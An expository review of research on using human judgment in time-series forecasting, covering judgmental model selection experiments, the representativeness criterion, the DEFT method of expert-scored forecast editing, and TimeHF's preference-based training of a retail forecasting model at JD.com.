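Cross-validation deals with part of this problem. It holds back some of the data and compares the models' forecasts of that data from several starting points, as *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, explains. It can test forecasts of any length, but the history must be long enough to hold some back, and it tests old forecasts rather than the new one.

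Petropoulos and colleagues proposed that people extend the series in their heads and reject any forecast that looks unreasonable compared with that extension. Their experiment didn't test this directly, but one result is consistent with it. In some rounds people saw only the forecasts, and in others they also saw how well each model fitted the past, its AIC value or both. The extra information made little difference, as one would expect if people were mainly judging the forecasts.

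Fotios Petropoulos and Enno Siemsen, two of the researchers, then turned the idea into an automatic criterion, which they call representativeness. In *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, they score a model before the outcome is known by comparing its forecasts of future periods with actual values from earlier ones. Suppose monthly sales have alternated between 100 and 110 units. A flat forecast of 105 is five units away from every past figure, while a forecast that continues the alternation matches them all, so the second forecast scores better. In their simulations, they used absolute differences and a discount factor of 0.5. They think the discounting may matter most when a series' patterns change over time.

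Their algebra shows how AIC can miss such a pattern. Let the gap between high and low months be γ, the standard deviation of the random noise σ and the number of months n. A flat forecast is always wrong by half the gap, which adds γ²/4 to its average squared error. If the models' parameters are known exactly, AICc, a version of AIC with a correction for short series, is expected to choose the seasonal model only if

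ln(1 + γ²/(4σ²)) > 2(n − 1) / ((n − 2)(n − 3))

With a gap of 10 units and 20 months of data, that requires noise with a standard deviation below about 14. With 80 months, the limit rises to about 31. Above the limit, the pattern is still there, but the improvement in fit is too small to justify the extra parameter.

Petropoulos and Siemsen then simulated 1,000 series for each combination of pattern, length and noise level, and counted how often each method chose the model with the right components. When the series had a seasonal pattern that one of the two models lacked, representativeness beat both AICc and cross-validation, particularly on short series. It also did better on short series when the missing component was a trend, but with 80 observations the three methods were nearly equal. When the series had neither trend nor seasonality, representativeness chose the needlessly complex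 model more often than AICc did. Like the participants, it seems to be good at identifying patterns but too inclined to choose seasonal models.

Choosing the right components also doesn't always give the best forecast. If a seasonal pattern is weak and the history is short, a model can estimate the pattern so poorly that leaving it out gives a smaller error. Petropoulos and Siemsen expected the methods to differ less on real data, whose patterns change. They then tested 103,830 real series, from yearly to hourly, and found that choosing by representativeness can improve accuracy there too.

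### Why realism does less harm here

A preference for forecasts that look like the past usually makes people worse forecasters. Harvey's conference talk *Judgment in forecasting* (2019) describes experiments in which people drew their own forecasts of noisy series. They scattered their forecasts around the best line, and did so more when the series was noisier, even though they knew they should give the most likely values and some were familiar with regression.

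The list of models prevents most of this damage. None of the four can produce random jumps, so someone who wants a more realistic forecast can only choose one with a trend or a seasonal pattern. Those patterns are often real, and AIC's penalty sometimes wrongly rules them out.

### Choosing from a track record

Planners sometimes have a record of how each model has done before. In *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, De Baets and Harvey (2020) showed 191 people such a record and had them choose between models. People chose better when the models differed more in quality and when the series had less noise. On average, their choices beat an equally weighted average of the models' forecasts.

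Harvey gave details in a talk before the paper came out. Each person saw the past forecasts of two models drawn over the actual values. One model was the best available, with its parameter set to match the process that generated the series, and the other was either exponential smoothing or a naive forecast. When the series had little noise and the alternative was the naive forecast, the chosen models had a mean absolute error of 4.87, against 7.83 for the average of the two. The advantage was smallest, 3.73 against 4.60, when the series were noisy and the alternative was exponential smoothing.

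Participants did this well even though they identified the better model less than two-thirds of the time, which suggests they were right more often when the difference between the models was large. But an average that includes a deliberately inferior model is easy to beat. The better model alone would have been more accurate than the participants' choices, and a program could have looked for it by calculating each model's past errors from the same record.

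In a second experiment, De Baets and Harvey asked 161 other people to make a forecast, showed them a model's forecast as advice, and let them revise their own. Better models had more influence on the final forecasts, and people became quicker to follow good models as they gained experience. So people can learn from a visible record which model to trust. The experiment doesn't show that their revised forecasts were better than the best model's.

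### Setting a parameter by eye

A person can also choose a model's parameters instead of choosing between models. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, asked people to set the smoothing parameter α of simple exponential smoothing and compared their choices with an algorithm's. A high α makes the forecast follow recent sales closely. In the earlier example, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 would change the new level from 420 to 480.

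They concluded that judgment could improve accuracy on this task, but that people also anchored, staying too close to a number they had already seen. Choosing α requires judging how much of the series' latest movement will last and giving the answer as a number. The question about trend needs only a yes or a no, so anchoring has less effect on it.

### What a formula leaves for a person

The participants in the 2018 experiment had no information about the products or businesses behind the graphs, so the study tested only how well they could judge patterns in the graphs and the figures shown with them. A program can use the same data, and representativeness is one attempt to do so. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes another, a neural network trained to recognise which exponential smoothing model had generated a series. On 128,000 simulated series, the network identified the seasonal period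 correctly 97.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for AIC.

Choosing a model is harder for real series, because no simple model generated them. In those simulations AIC tended to choose a trend when there was none, but on the 32 real series it chose trends too rarely. Still, programs are getting better at this kind of judgment, and fatigue doesn't affect them. The 2018 task took people about half an hour, or roughly a minute per series. At that rate, a panel of five would need almost 80 hours of work in total for 1,000 products, and large retailers can need millions of forecasts.

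The cost was disputed when Petropoulos presented the idea to practitioners. Tashman (2019) reports in *Editor-in-Chief Len Tashman's Preview of the Summer 2019 Issue of Foresight* that Paul Goodwin found the results reassuring for forecasters who choose their own models, while Eric Stellwagen questioned whether the method was practical. Petropoulos and colleagues had already suggested using panels only for products that are both important and hard to forecast.

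On those products a planner may know things that don't show up in any pattern. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* gives the example of salespeople who sense their customers' mood, which is hard to put into a model. Planners could use such knowledge when they answer the two questions. For example, they could leave the trend box unticked if they know the company has withdrawn a product's marketing, even if past sales had risen steeply. Managers already overrule software in similar ways, such as choosing a seasonal model when the algorithm finds no seasonality, because they believe it fits their business better. The selection experiments don't show how often these managers are right.

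A list of four models also limits what a planner with inside knowledge can express. None of the models can produce a forecast that follows demand but never exceeds 600 units a day, so the planner who knows about the warehouse could only choose the least bad one.

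## Editing a frozen model's forecast with an expert's scores

A program that builds new forecasts could come closer to the one this planner wants than a fixed list of models can, and the planner would only have to score its attempts. Le and colleagues published such a method, DEFT (Decomposed Expert-guided ForecasT), in July 2026. The expert scores complete forecasts, and the program uses the scores to make new ones, then returns the highest-scoring forecast it has tried. The forecasting model stays frozen, whereas some other methods use people's judgments to change its parameters.

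The expert in the main experiments was a program that scored each candidate by comparing it with the true future, which no planner can do. The results therefore show how much a search can gain from very good scores, but not whether people could supply them.

### The rival methods

The simplest way to use a query budget is best-of-N. Le and colleagues tried it with two kinds of list. The first contains quantile paths. The model gives a range of possible sales for each day, and a quantile path takes the same position in that range every day, so the 90% path is high all month. The middle path is the default. The second list contains the default and random paths from the model's distribution.

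The cross-entropy method makes its own candidates by adding a random change to each day:

sales on day h = μ_h + σ_h × random draw

At first μ is the default. After each round, the method keeps the best-scoring fifth of the candidates, sets μ to their mean and σ to their standard deviation, and draws again. With 32 queries, it runs four rounds of eight candidates and keeps two from each. A variant, surrogate CEM, also fits a quick-to-compute formula to the scores so far and uses it to choose which new candidates to show the expert.

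Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that estimates the score of any untried forecast and the uncertainty of that estimate. The experiments used a version called TuRBO-1, which searches a region around the best forecast so far, widening it after successes and narrowing it after repeated failures. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of scores, so the researchers ran it only up to 16 queries.

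The cross-entropy method and TuRBO-1 both treat a thirty-day forecast as thirty separate numbers. This is a problem because independent random changes to thirty days rarely come close to the correction the forecast needs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a change and the needed correction, each written as a list of daily numbers, so that c is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match. If the change also has the ideal size, it cuts the squared error by a fraction c². For independent random changes, c is typically about 0.18 or −0.18, which gives a cut of at most 3%. Even the best of 32 such changes has a c of only about 0.38, which gives a cut of 14%.

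A change to the whole month can do far better. Suppose daily sales average 50 units above the default, with a standard deviation of 50. Raising each day's forecast by 50 units then halves the squared error.

### How DEFT spends 32 queries

DEFT makes such changes easy to find by splitting every path into two parts. The trend T is a moving average, and the remainder S is whatever is left:

T(y) = moving average of y

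S(y) = y − T(y)

The program bases the length of the average on the strongest cycle in the series, which for daily sales would often be a week. If a path predicts 480 units on a Saturday and its trend that day is 400, the remainder is 80. Because a trend and a remainder add up to a complete forecast, DEFT can join the trend of one path to the remainder of another.

With a budget of 32, it spends half the queries on parts of the model's own paths and half on new ones.

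1. DEFT takes four trends and four remainders from the model's paths, spaced evenly across the set.
2. It joins every trend to every remainder, which makes 16 forecasts, and the expert scores each of them. Call the score of trend i with remainder j v_ij.
3. Each trend gets the highest score of any forecast that contains it, and so does each remainder: u_i = max over j of v_ij, and u_j = max over i of v_ij.
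4. The best trends and the best remainders become the centres of two Gaussian distributions. The widths come from how much the model's own trends and remainders vary, so the search ranges more widely where the model is less certain.
5. In each of four rounds, DEFT draws two new trends and two new remainders, joins them in all four ways and asks for four scores. It then refits both distributions to the best parts of that round.
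6. After 16 + 4 × 4 = 32 queries, it returns the forecast with the highest score from either stage.

Each score counts twice, once for the trend and once for the remainder, although the expert only ever sees complete forecasts.

With these numbers, DEFT has very few samples to fit a distribution to. It keeps the top fifth of the parts, so it can keep only one trend out of four or two. A single trend has a standard deviation of zero, so if the program followed the printed formula, the last three rounds would repeatedly score the same forecast. The program presumably sets a minimum width for the distribution, as the competing cross-entropy method does. The problem is smaller with 128 queries, because DEFT then draws eight trends and eight remainders in each round. With two or four queries, there are no refinement rounds.

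Le and colleagues follow one edit in detail, on a series from the NN5 dataset. The first 16 queries cut the mean squared error to 27.43, already slightly better than the 27.75 that best-of-N over quantile paths reached with all 32 queries. The refinement rounds then cut it to 24.81, 20% below the default. The best scores varied by 6.2 across trends but only 1.8 across remainders, so the choice of trend mattered much more than the choice of remainder.

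The default forecast for that series was too flat, with a standard deviation of 4.51 against 7.17 for the actual values. DEFT raised it to 5.71 and improved the forecast most at the peaks. The simulated expert had information about which days the swings fell on, which a planner who simply prefers jagged forecasts would lack.

### Results on 78 datasets

The main experiments used 42 datasets from ChronosBench and 36 from GIFT-Eval, two collections for comparing forecasting models, with up to 1,000 series from each. The frozen models were Google's TimesFM 2, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Salesforce's Moirai 2. The query budgets were powers of two from 2 to 128, and the researchers ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

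The simulated expert gave four types of feedback: a three-level rating, a five-level rating, a preference between the candidate and the default, and a preference between the candidate and the best forecast so far. The table gives each method's MASE relative to the default's, averaged over budgets and feedback types. A value below 1 means the method improved on the default.

| Method | TimesFM, ChronosBench | TimesFM, GIFT-Eval | Chronos, ChronosBench | Chronos, GIFT-Eval | Moirai, ChronosBench | Moirai, GIFT-Eval |
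| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEFT | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Best-of-N, quantile paths | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.935 |
| Surrogate CEM | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.980 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| TuRBO-1 (up to 16 queries) | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Best-of-N, random paths | 1.127 | 1.141 | 1.121 | 1.166 | 1.031 | 1.058 |

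DEFT cut the error by about 16% with TimesFM and by 7% to 15% with the other two models. The methods that changed each day separately gained 4% at most, as the geometry would suggest. (TuRBO-1's average leaves out the larger budgets, which puts it at a disadvantage.)

Best-of-N over quantile paths is much simpler than DEFT, and with TimesFM and Moirai it achieved roughly 70% of DEFT's gain. With Chronos it was slightly ahead of DEFT on both benchmarks, though by only 0.002 on GIFT-Eval. Le and colleagues attribute this to Chronos's well-calibrated quantiles, which leave less for an editor to correct. An organisation that can ask its expert for only a few scores might therefore do nearly as well by showing them a low path, a high path and a few in between. The case for DEFT is stronger when the expert can score many forecasts, because DEFT kept improving after best-of-N had levelled off.

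DEFT also improved on the default more often, in 80% to 96% of cases, compared with 62% to 76% for the quantile list. Some of that difference arises because the list contains the default, and when best-of-N returns it unchanged, the result counts as a draw, not an improvement.

### Which parts of DEFT matter

The researchers removed parts of DEFT one at a time and averaged the results over budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The figures below are ordinary MASE values, so the two columns are not comparable.

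| Version | Chronos | TimesFM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DEFT | 1.093 | 2.438 |
| No refinement rounds | 1.107 | 2.501 |
| No split into trend and remainder | 1.205 | 2.598 |
| Searches only the trend | 1.209 | 2.598 |
| Does not start from the model's paths | 1.274 | 2.721 |
| Searches only the remainder | 1.329 | 2.793 |

Le and colleagues' results suggest that refinement adds modestly to the first stage, although their paper concludes that it adds substantially. Without the refinement rounds, DEFT spends its whole budget on recombining parts of the model's own paths, and its error is 1.3% higher with Chronos and 2.6% higher with TimesFM. Dropping the split raises the error by 10% with Chronos and 7% with TimesFM.

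Recombination would be convenient for a real planner, who could score the entire list in one sitting, in any order, or share it with a colleague. Refinement requires scoring in rounds, because the program needs one set of scores before it can produce the next set of forecasts.

The best number of refinement rounds grew with the query budget, from two at 32 queries to five at 64. With 128 queries, Chronos kept improving with more rounds, while TimesFM did best with five and slightly worse with six. Giving each part its average score instead of its highest changed the MASE by less than 0.001.

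### Coarse ratings and ties

Best-of-N over random paths made the forecasts worse in all six comparisons. With TimesFM on ChronosBench, the squared error rose by 30%. The default's lead over random paths explains why few of them were good. But the default was also one of the candidates, so a judge who can see the future should have picked it whenever nothing else was better.

Le and colleagues say only that random paths are noisy candidates. Ties are a likely reason for the damage, according to a calculation that uses their rating formula but does not appear in their paper. Let x be a candidate's squared error divided by the default's. On a scale with N levels, and without added noise, the formula reduces to

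grade = 1 + round((N − 1) / (1 + x))

The default has x = 1, which earns it the middle grade on either scale.

| Grade | Squared error relative to the default, three levels | Squared error relative to the default, five levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | – | below 0.14 |
| 4 | – | 0.14 to 0.60 |
| 3 | below 0.33 | 0.60 to 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 3 | 1.67 to 7 |
| 1 | above 3 | above 7 |

On the three-level scale, a forecast gets the same grade as the default if its squared error is between one-third and three times the default's. If the default typically misses by 15 units a day, a forecast that misses by 9 units gets the same grade as one that misses by 25.

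A random path usually has about twice the default's squared error, so the two get the same grade on a three-level scale. If 31 random paths and the default all get grade 2, a program that breaks ties at random will almost always return a random path. On a five-level scale, the same random path gets grade 2 and the default gets grade 3, so the default beats it.

The three-level ratings can't explain all of the harm. If they alone did harm, and doubled the squared error, the average over the four feedback types would rise by about a quarter. With Chronos on GIFT-Eval, it rose by 77%. The preference feedback may also have produced harmful ties, for example if the default got the same −1 as the random paths that lost to it.

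This problem affects quantile paths less because their levels differ so much. When sales run high all month, a high path can cut the squared error by more than two-thirds and be the only one to get the top grade. Still, anyone who collects coarse ratings should keep the default unless another candidate scores strictly higher. Under this formula, that rule would have guaranteed that best-of-N never raised the squared error.

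### What an expert who knows the future can't show

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated expert lacks a human analyst's noise, miscalibration and contextual knowledge. Their formulas have a setting for random noise, which tends to average out over many scores. The simulated expert also knows things that nobody could know in advance, which is a larger problem than noise.

Suppose a model already forecasts as well as any forecaster could, and next month's sales will differ from its forecast by the same unpredictable amount every day, with a standard deviation of 50 units. A simulated expert chooses among the model's forecast, a path 50 units higher and a path 50 units lower. By always picking the path closest to actual sales, it cuts the expected squared error by 79%. A human expert can't cut the expected error at all, because we have assumed that no one can forecast better than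 the model. An experiment with this simulated expert would therefore show a large benefit from expert feedback, even though no human expert could improve the forecast.

The models in the DEFT experiments were not perfect, so some of the gain came from correcting errors that a well-informed person might have noticed. The design can't separate this from the gain that came from seeing the future.

Later work by Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, *A Verifier from the Past* (2026), gives an idea of how much hindsight can help. They also kept their forecasting models frozen and used GIFT-Eval as one of their benchmarks. They made candidate forecasts by giving a model altered versions of the same history, such as only the most recent half. To choose among the alterations without seeing the future, their program hid stretches of the past, forecast them and checked the results. It then averaged the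 default forecast with those from up to three alterations that had beaten the default in these tests.

The continuous ranked probability score measured the error of the whole probability forecast on the 53 parts of GIFT-Eval that allowed a fair comparison.

| How the candidate was chosen | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- |
| By tests on past data | 0.4–1.3% |
| Best single alteration for each dataset | 1.4–4.1% |
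| Best alteration for each forecast, using the true outcome | 17–19% |

Choosing alterations using the true outcome gained more than ten times as much as choosing them using past data. Tests on past data ranked the alterations fairly well for a dataset as a whole, with a median rank correlation of 0.63 between past and actual performance, but the correlation was only 0.25 for individual forecasts. The gap between the two ways of choosing was smaller when measured by MASE, with the alteration that did best on past data capturing about 27% of the reduction available with hindsight.

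A planner could do better than those tests, because a planner may know next month's marketing plans, which past data don't contain. But a real expert might improve the forecast by only 1% where a simulated one improved it by 16%. The tests need no expert, and they lowered MASE by between 0.5% and 5.9% for all four models on all three benchmarks that Choudhry and colleagues tried. An organisation should therefore compare its planner with a default forecast to which the tests have already been applied.

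Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, keep the two kinds of selection apart. They use the true outcome only to measure how good a model's best candidate could be, and treat the median of the candidates as the practical rule. They also work out how many risky candidates even a perfect judge needs. Suppose an altered input gives a good forecast with probability p and a bad one otherwise. If the default is not on the list, the best of N altered forecasts beats it on average only if

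N > ln((bad − good) / (default − good)) / ln(1 / (1 − p))

where "good", "bad" and "default" stand for the errors of the three forecasts. If the default's error is 1, a good forecast's is 0.8, a bad one's is 1.5 and one altered forecast in ten is good, the judge needs 12 candidates.

### A physics check that can't see the future

One of the DEFT experiments used an expert that had no access to the outcome. Le and colleagues had Chronos-2 forecast the movements of atoms in a solid electrolyte made of lithium, phosphorus, sulphur and germanium. The model used 192 time steps to predict the next 1,000, for 150 coordinates at once. The expert was a program that calculated the share of bonds between neighbouring atoms that the forecast distorted beyond a fixed tolerance. The data and the scoring rule came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Accelerating Long-Term Molecular Dynamics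 with Physics-Informed Time-Series Forecasting* (2025).

DEFT reduced these violations by 13% with 32 queries, 30% with 64 and 34% with 128. Best-of-N over quantile paths levelled off at a reduction of about 21%, and DEFT had overtaken it by 64 queries. Both methods had a higher squared error against the true trajectory than the default forecast, even though the default moved the atoms in a staircase pattern that no real atom would follow. DEFT increased the error less than best-of-N did at every budget.

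The rise in error need not count against DEFT here. The same material could have produced many trajectories besides the true one, and a chemist may care more about realistic motion than about matching that one. But physical plausibility and accuracy are different goals, and this check measured only plausibility. Because DEFT's search aimed to reduce violations, the reduction is evidence that the search works, but only weak evidence that the motion is realistic in other ways.

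The results are less encouraging for planners, because the only scores in the paper that someone could have had in advance made the forecasts more plausible but less accurate.

### Human scorers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of DEFT with human scorers. Studies of people's ratings in other settings have found mixed results.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared simulated and human ratings as training data for a program that learns what counts as good behaviour. People varied in how many rating levels they used, from four to 12, and often gave different ratings to behaviour of similar quality. Yet the program did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones. That is a good sign for methods that depend on noisy scores, but these raters could watch all of the behaviour they were judging, while a planner has to rate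 a forecast before seeing any of the sales.

Ratings made before the outcome is known look much less promising. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people's average ratings of the written reasoning behind tournament forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. If a planner's scores were no better than that, the top-scoring of 32 candidates would be just 0.14 standard deviations more accurate than the average one. This is a reason for caution, but we can't use it to estimate how well a planner's scores would track accuracy, because rating an explanation is a different task from rating a sales forecast.

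*Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Optimization for Improved Time Series Forecasting* (Tiomoko, Cherkaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest system to DEFT that uses real people, although they give instructions instead of scores. An expert types a correction, such as an instruction to raise the highest values by 10% to 50%. A language model turns it into code, and an optimiser tests the change on held-back data and keeps it if it reduces the error. The evidence for the experts' contribution is three examples in which the correction helped. Automatic corrections, made without an expert, cut the squared error by about 5% on average across seven models on one dataset.

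Testing corrections on held-back data protects against bad advice. *CastClaw* (2026), which describes another forecasting system that lets people intervene, notes that poorly calibrated corrections can reduce accuracy. But the test can also reject the most valuable advice. If the warehouse limit starts next month, a forecast capped at 600 units will look worse than the default on last month's sales, and the optimiser will reject it. DEFT doesn't test corrections this way, so both the planner's news and the planner's mistakes can affect the forecast.

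Scoring also takes time. If a planner needs 15 seconds to score a forecast, 32 queries take eight minutes per product, and 1,000 products take about 133 hours. A warehouse planner who can state the limit doesn't need to do this work, because a program can replace every figure above 600 with 600. DEFT would probably find only an approximate answer, because a lower trend that brings the busy days under 600 also lowers the quiet ones. Scoring is more useful to a planner who can see that a forecast is wrong but can't say how to fix it.

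## Training a forecasting model on experts' comparisons

DEFT leaves the model unchanged, so it needs an expert every time it edits a forecast. The alternative is to collect experts' judgments once and train the model on them, so that its later forecasts improve without anyone scoring them. *TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com and calls it the first method for training time-series forecasters on human feedback.

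### From ranking answers to ranking forecasts

The idea comes from language models, where developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that people can't give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably compare two. A program then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number, so that the chance of people preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two numbers:

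P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Further training makes high-reward answers more likely and penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that good comparisons can be slow and expensive to collect.

This training relies on a language model giving every possible answer a probability. It raises the probability of good answers and measures drift by how much the probabilities have changed. But many forecasting models output only a number, such as 420 units. They give no probability for 400, so this training can't make 400 more probable.

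### How TimeHF learns from a pair

JD's model went through three stages of training. It first learned general patterns from 210 billion data points, about three-quarters of them from JD's own sales. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, it trained further on particular kinds of product. The last was the feedback stage, in which each example contained a sales history and two forecasts of what came next, one labelled good and the other bad.

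To supply the missing probabilities, Qi and colleagues treat each forecast as the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the squared distance from the centre, so the probabilities all turn into squared distances. Let f be the model's current forecast for one day, g the good forecast, b the bad one and s the model's forecast before the feedback stage. Leaving out constants, the formulas reduce to

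reward = −½(f − g)²

baseline = −½(f − b)²

drift penalty = ½β(f − s)²

advantage = reward − baseline − drift penalty

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the forecast, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Taken literally, these formulas reward the model for overshooting the good forecast. If the bad forecast is at 0 and the good one is at 1, the reward minus the baseline is f − ½, which is 0.5 at the good forecast and 1.5 at a forecast of 2. The drift penalty limits this, but if the model started at the bad forecast and β is below 1, the advantage still peaks beyond the good forecast.

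A second part of the training objective keeps the model's forecast close to the two forecasts being compared. It adds the squared distances from both, and it worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the good forecast and 0.2 on the bad one. On its own, this part pulls the model towards the weighted average of the two. Including the bad forecast may help for the same reason that averaging forecasts usually does.

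### What the feedback stage added

The researchers tested a version with 300 million parameters on more than 30,000 products, using sales from April 2024 onwards. They measured accuracy over the days that a new stock order has to cover:

accuracy = 1 − |total sales − total forecast| / total sales

Overestimates on some days cancel out underestimates on others, which suits a company deciding how much to order. The paper gives only relative improvements over JD's existing system. If that system's accuracy were 60%, for example, a 10% improvement would raise it to 66%. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

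| Products | Improvement without feedback stage | Improvement with feedback stage | Rise due to feedback stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.98% | 14.77% | 3.4% |
| Bestsellers | 17.99% | 20.08% | 1.8% |
| Seasonal | 9.62% | 14.42% | 4.4% |
| Rarely sold | 9.46% | 29.51% | 18.3% |
| New | 0.84% | 3.99% | 3.1% |

The large improvement for rarely sold products is hard to interpret. It hardly changed the overall figure, so either these products were a small part of the test or forecasts for them were very inaccurate to begin with. For example, if the existing system's accuracy on these products were 20%, the feedback stage would have raised the new model's accuracy from about 22% to 26%.

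Qi and colleagues also gave the same fine-tuned model other kinds of feedback training.

| Feedback training | Improvement over JD's existing system |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.98% |
| PPO, a standard method | 10.98% |
| DPO, which needs no reward model | 11.15% |
| RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO | 11.36% |
| TimeHF without the squared-distance terms | 12.34% |
| TimeHF without the pull towards the bad forecast | 13.23% |
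| Full TimeHF | 14.77% |

The three methods borrowed from language models gained almost nothing. Nearly two-thirds of TimeHF's gain disappeared without the squared-distance terms, which pull the model towards particular numbers. Still, it mattered which forecast had the good label. When the two had equal weights in those terms, the improvement was 10.84%, slightly worse than with no feedback stage at all. (The paper doesn't mention separate data for choosing the weights, so the 14.77% may be a little flattering.)

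JD began using the new model in December 2024 to reorder stock automatically for 20,000 products, and Qi and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 33.21%. That is the improvement of the whole new system over the old one, so it can't be credited to the experts. In the earlier test, only about a quarter of the improvement came from adding the feedback stage.

### Who decided which forecast was good?

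The paper describes the pairs in more than one way. According to the main text, they come from forecasting models that JD's data analysts built, which are supposed to reflect the analysts' experience. A later passage describes the bad forecast as the large model's own prediction.

The appendix gives a different account. Business experts in areas such as books and electronics made forecasts, which the researchers paired with the large model's. The experts then evaluated the pairs, but the label "good" went to whichever forecast had the smaller error. Nobody can know that error until the sales are in. If the appendix is right, actual sales determined the labels, and the experts mainly contributed forecasts, which this kind of expert is supposed to be bad at making. Some of the forecasts labeled good would also have been the large model's.

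There were 4,532 of these pairs, including 1,711 for food and lifestyle products and only 47 for fashion. They may show that a model can learn from experts' forecasts once the better ones have been identified in hindsight, but they provide little evidence about whether experts can recognise a better forecast in advance.

A second experiment in the paper comes closer to pure evaluation. JD's model and several others produced forecasts for four public datasets of readings from electricity transformers, and engineers labelled 10,585 pairs of these forecasts by hand. The feedback stage cut the squared error by 0.8% to 7.2% for forecasts 21 steps long, and by 0.4% to 0.8% for forecasts 96 steps long. But the outcomes were already available, and the paper doesn't say whether the engineers looked at them. The engineers were also experts in algorithms, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew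 anything about electricity transformers.

### Expert labels and outcome labels

Outcome labels are also sometimes wrong, because the worse forecast can be closer by luck. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units and a planner forecasts 120. Sales vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so the model's forecast is the best possible. The planner's forecast will still be closer whenever sales exceed 110, which happens 31% of the time.

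These errors tend to cancel out. If the same situation came up 25 times, there would be about a 98% chance that most of the labels favoured the model's forecast. An expert's errors may not cancel out, because a planner who prefers jagged forecasts to smooth ones will keep preferring them however many pairs there are. Outcome labels are also free, and JD has them for every product it sells.

An expert's label is more useful when the outcome is years away or was a fluke. If a storm closed the warehouse for a week in March, the lower of two forecasts will have the smaller error, but a planner who remembers the storm can say that the higher one was more sensible.

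Experts' forecasts may also be useful training material because they can be steadier than sales. A rarely sold product might sell nothing for six days and three units on the seventh, so an expert's forecast of 0.4 units a day could guide the model better than the sales themselves. This might explain some of the large gain on such products. Qi and colleagues report no test that repeats the feedback stage with actual sales in place of the good forecasts, so the gain from using experts instead of outcomes is unknown.

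### Rewards that need no expert

Most other researchers who have applied this kind of training to forecasting models have done so without human judgments. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes a similar shift in training language models, where programs that check mathematical answers and code can replace expensive human preferences. Forecasts suit this approach because they can eventually be checked against the outcome.

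*LangTime* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for forecasting close to the true values. On one of the electricity transformer datasets that Qi and colleagues used, this training cut the squared error of 96-step forecasts by 1.2%, compared with 0.7% for TimeHF's feedback stage. The models and their starting points differ, but these results give no sign that training on human labels works better than training on outcomes.

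Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that removing people is an advantage because it avoids subjective feedback and costs much less. Their reward for a financial forecast is 2e^(−MSE) − 1, where MSE is the mean squared error. The reward equals 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches −1 as the error grows.

A reward like this can also show that every candidate is poor, which a comparison between them can't. *TimeRFT* (2026) rates each forecast relative to others from the same model. A poor forecast can therefore score above average in a bad batch, so the method adds the true values to the batch as a standard.

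Some researchers use AI models instead of experts to make the comparisons. In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026), a language model that knows the outcomes compares pieces of financial advice. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons beat its 235-billion-parameter teacher on accuracy and the quality of its advice. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses an AI model to judge predicted movements in traffic. The model picks one of 12 predictions, which is then paired with each of the other 11 for training.

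Outcomes can't settle every choice between forecasts, though. *SynCast* (2025), which trains a model to forecast rain over the next few hours, describes a conflict between catching more rain and raising fewer false alarms. The radar record shows how often the model missed rain or raised a false alarm, but not how many false alarms a missed storm is worth. Forecasters and the people they warn could help decide that. *SynCast* instead uses standard accuracy measures for both aims, and *AlignPre* (2026) likewise trains a rain model directly on the scores that weather services use.

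Meteorologists have compared many such forecasts, but to evaluate models, not to train them. For *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025), 160 meteorologists in China each assessed 23 cases, with the competing forecasts shown side by side without the models' names. In one version of the task, they could also see what the radar later recorded. The total of 3,680 assessments is not far short of JD's 4,532 pairs, so experts could probably supply enough comparisons for training.

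As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a forecasting model trained on preferences that domain experts gave before the outcome was known. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) reviews work up to April 2026, and none of the main methods it discusses trains a model on people's preferences.

### Training compared with editing

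Training makes much better use of an expert's time. At 15 seconds each, comparing 4,532 pairs would take about 19 hours, and the trained model could then forecast any number of products. Editing forecasts for JD's 20,000 products, with 32 scores for each, would take about 2,700 hours every time the company needed new ones. (JD's experts will have spent longer than 19 hours if they wrote forecasts, as the appendix says.)

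But mistakes spread just as widely. If a planner overrates high December forecasts while editing, only the products the planner scored are affected, but a model trained on those judgments may forecast December too high for the whole catalogue. Changing a model's parameters can also make it worse at what it already does well. Xie and colleagues warn that a model may forget earlier patterns or overfit a small set of examples, and they cite a case where further training improved point forecasts but could make probability forecasts worse. A company would need to check for these problems before relying on the new version, and to keep the old one.

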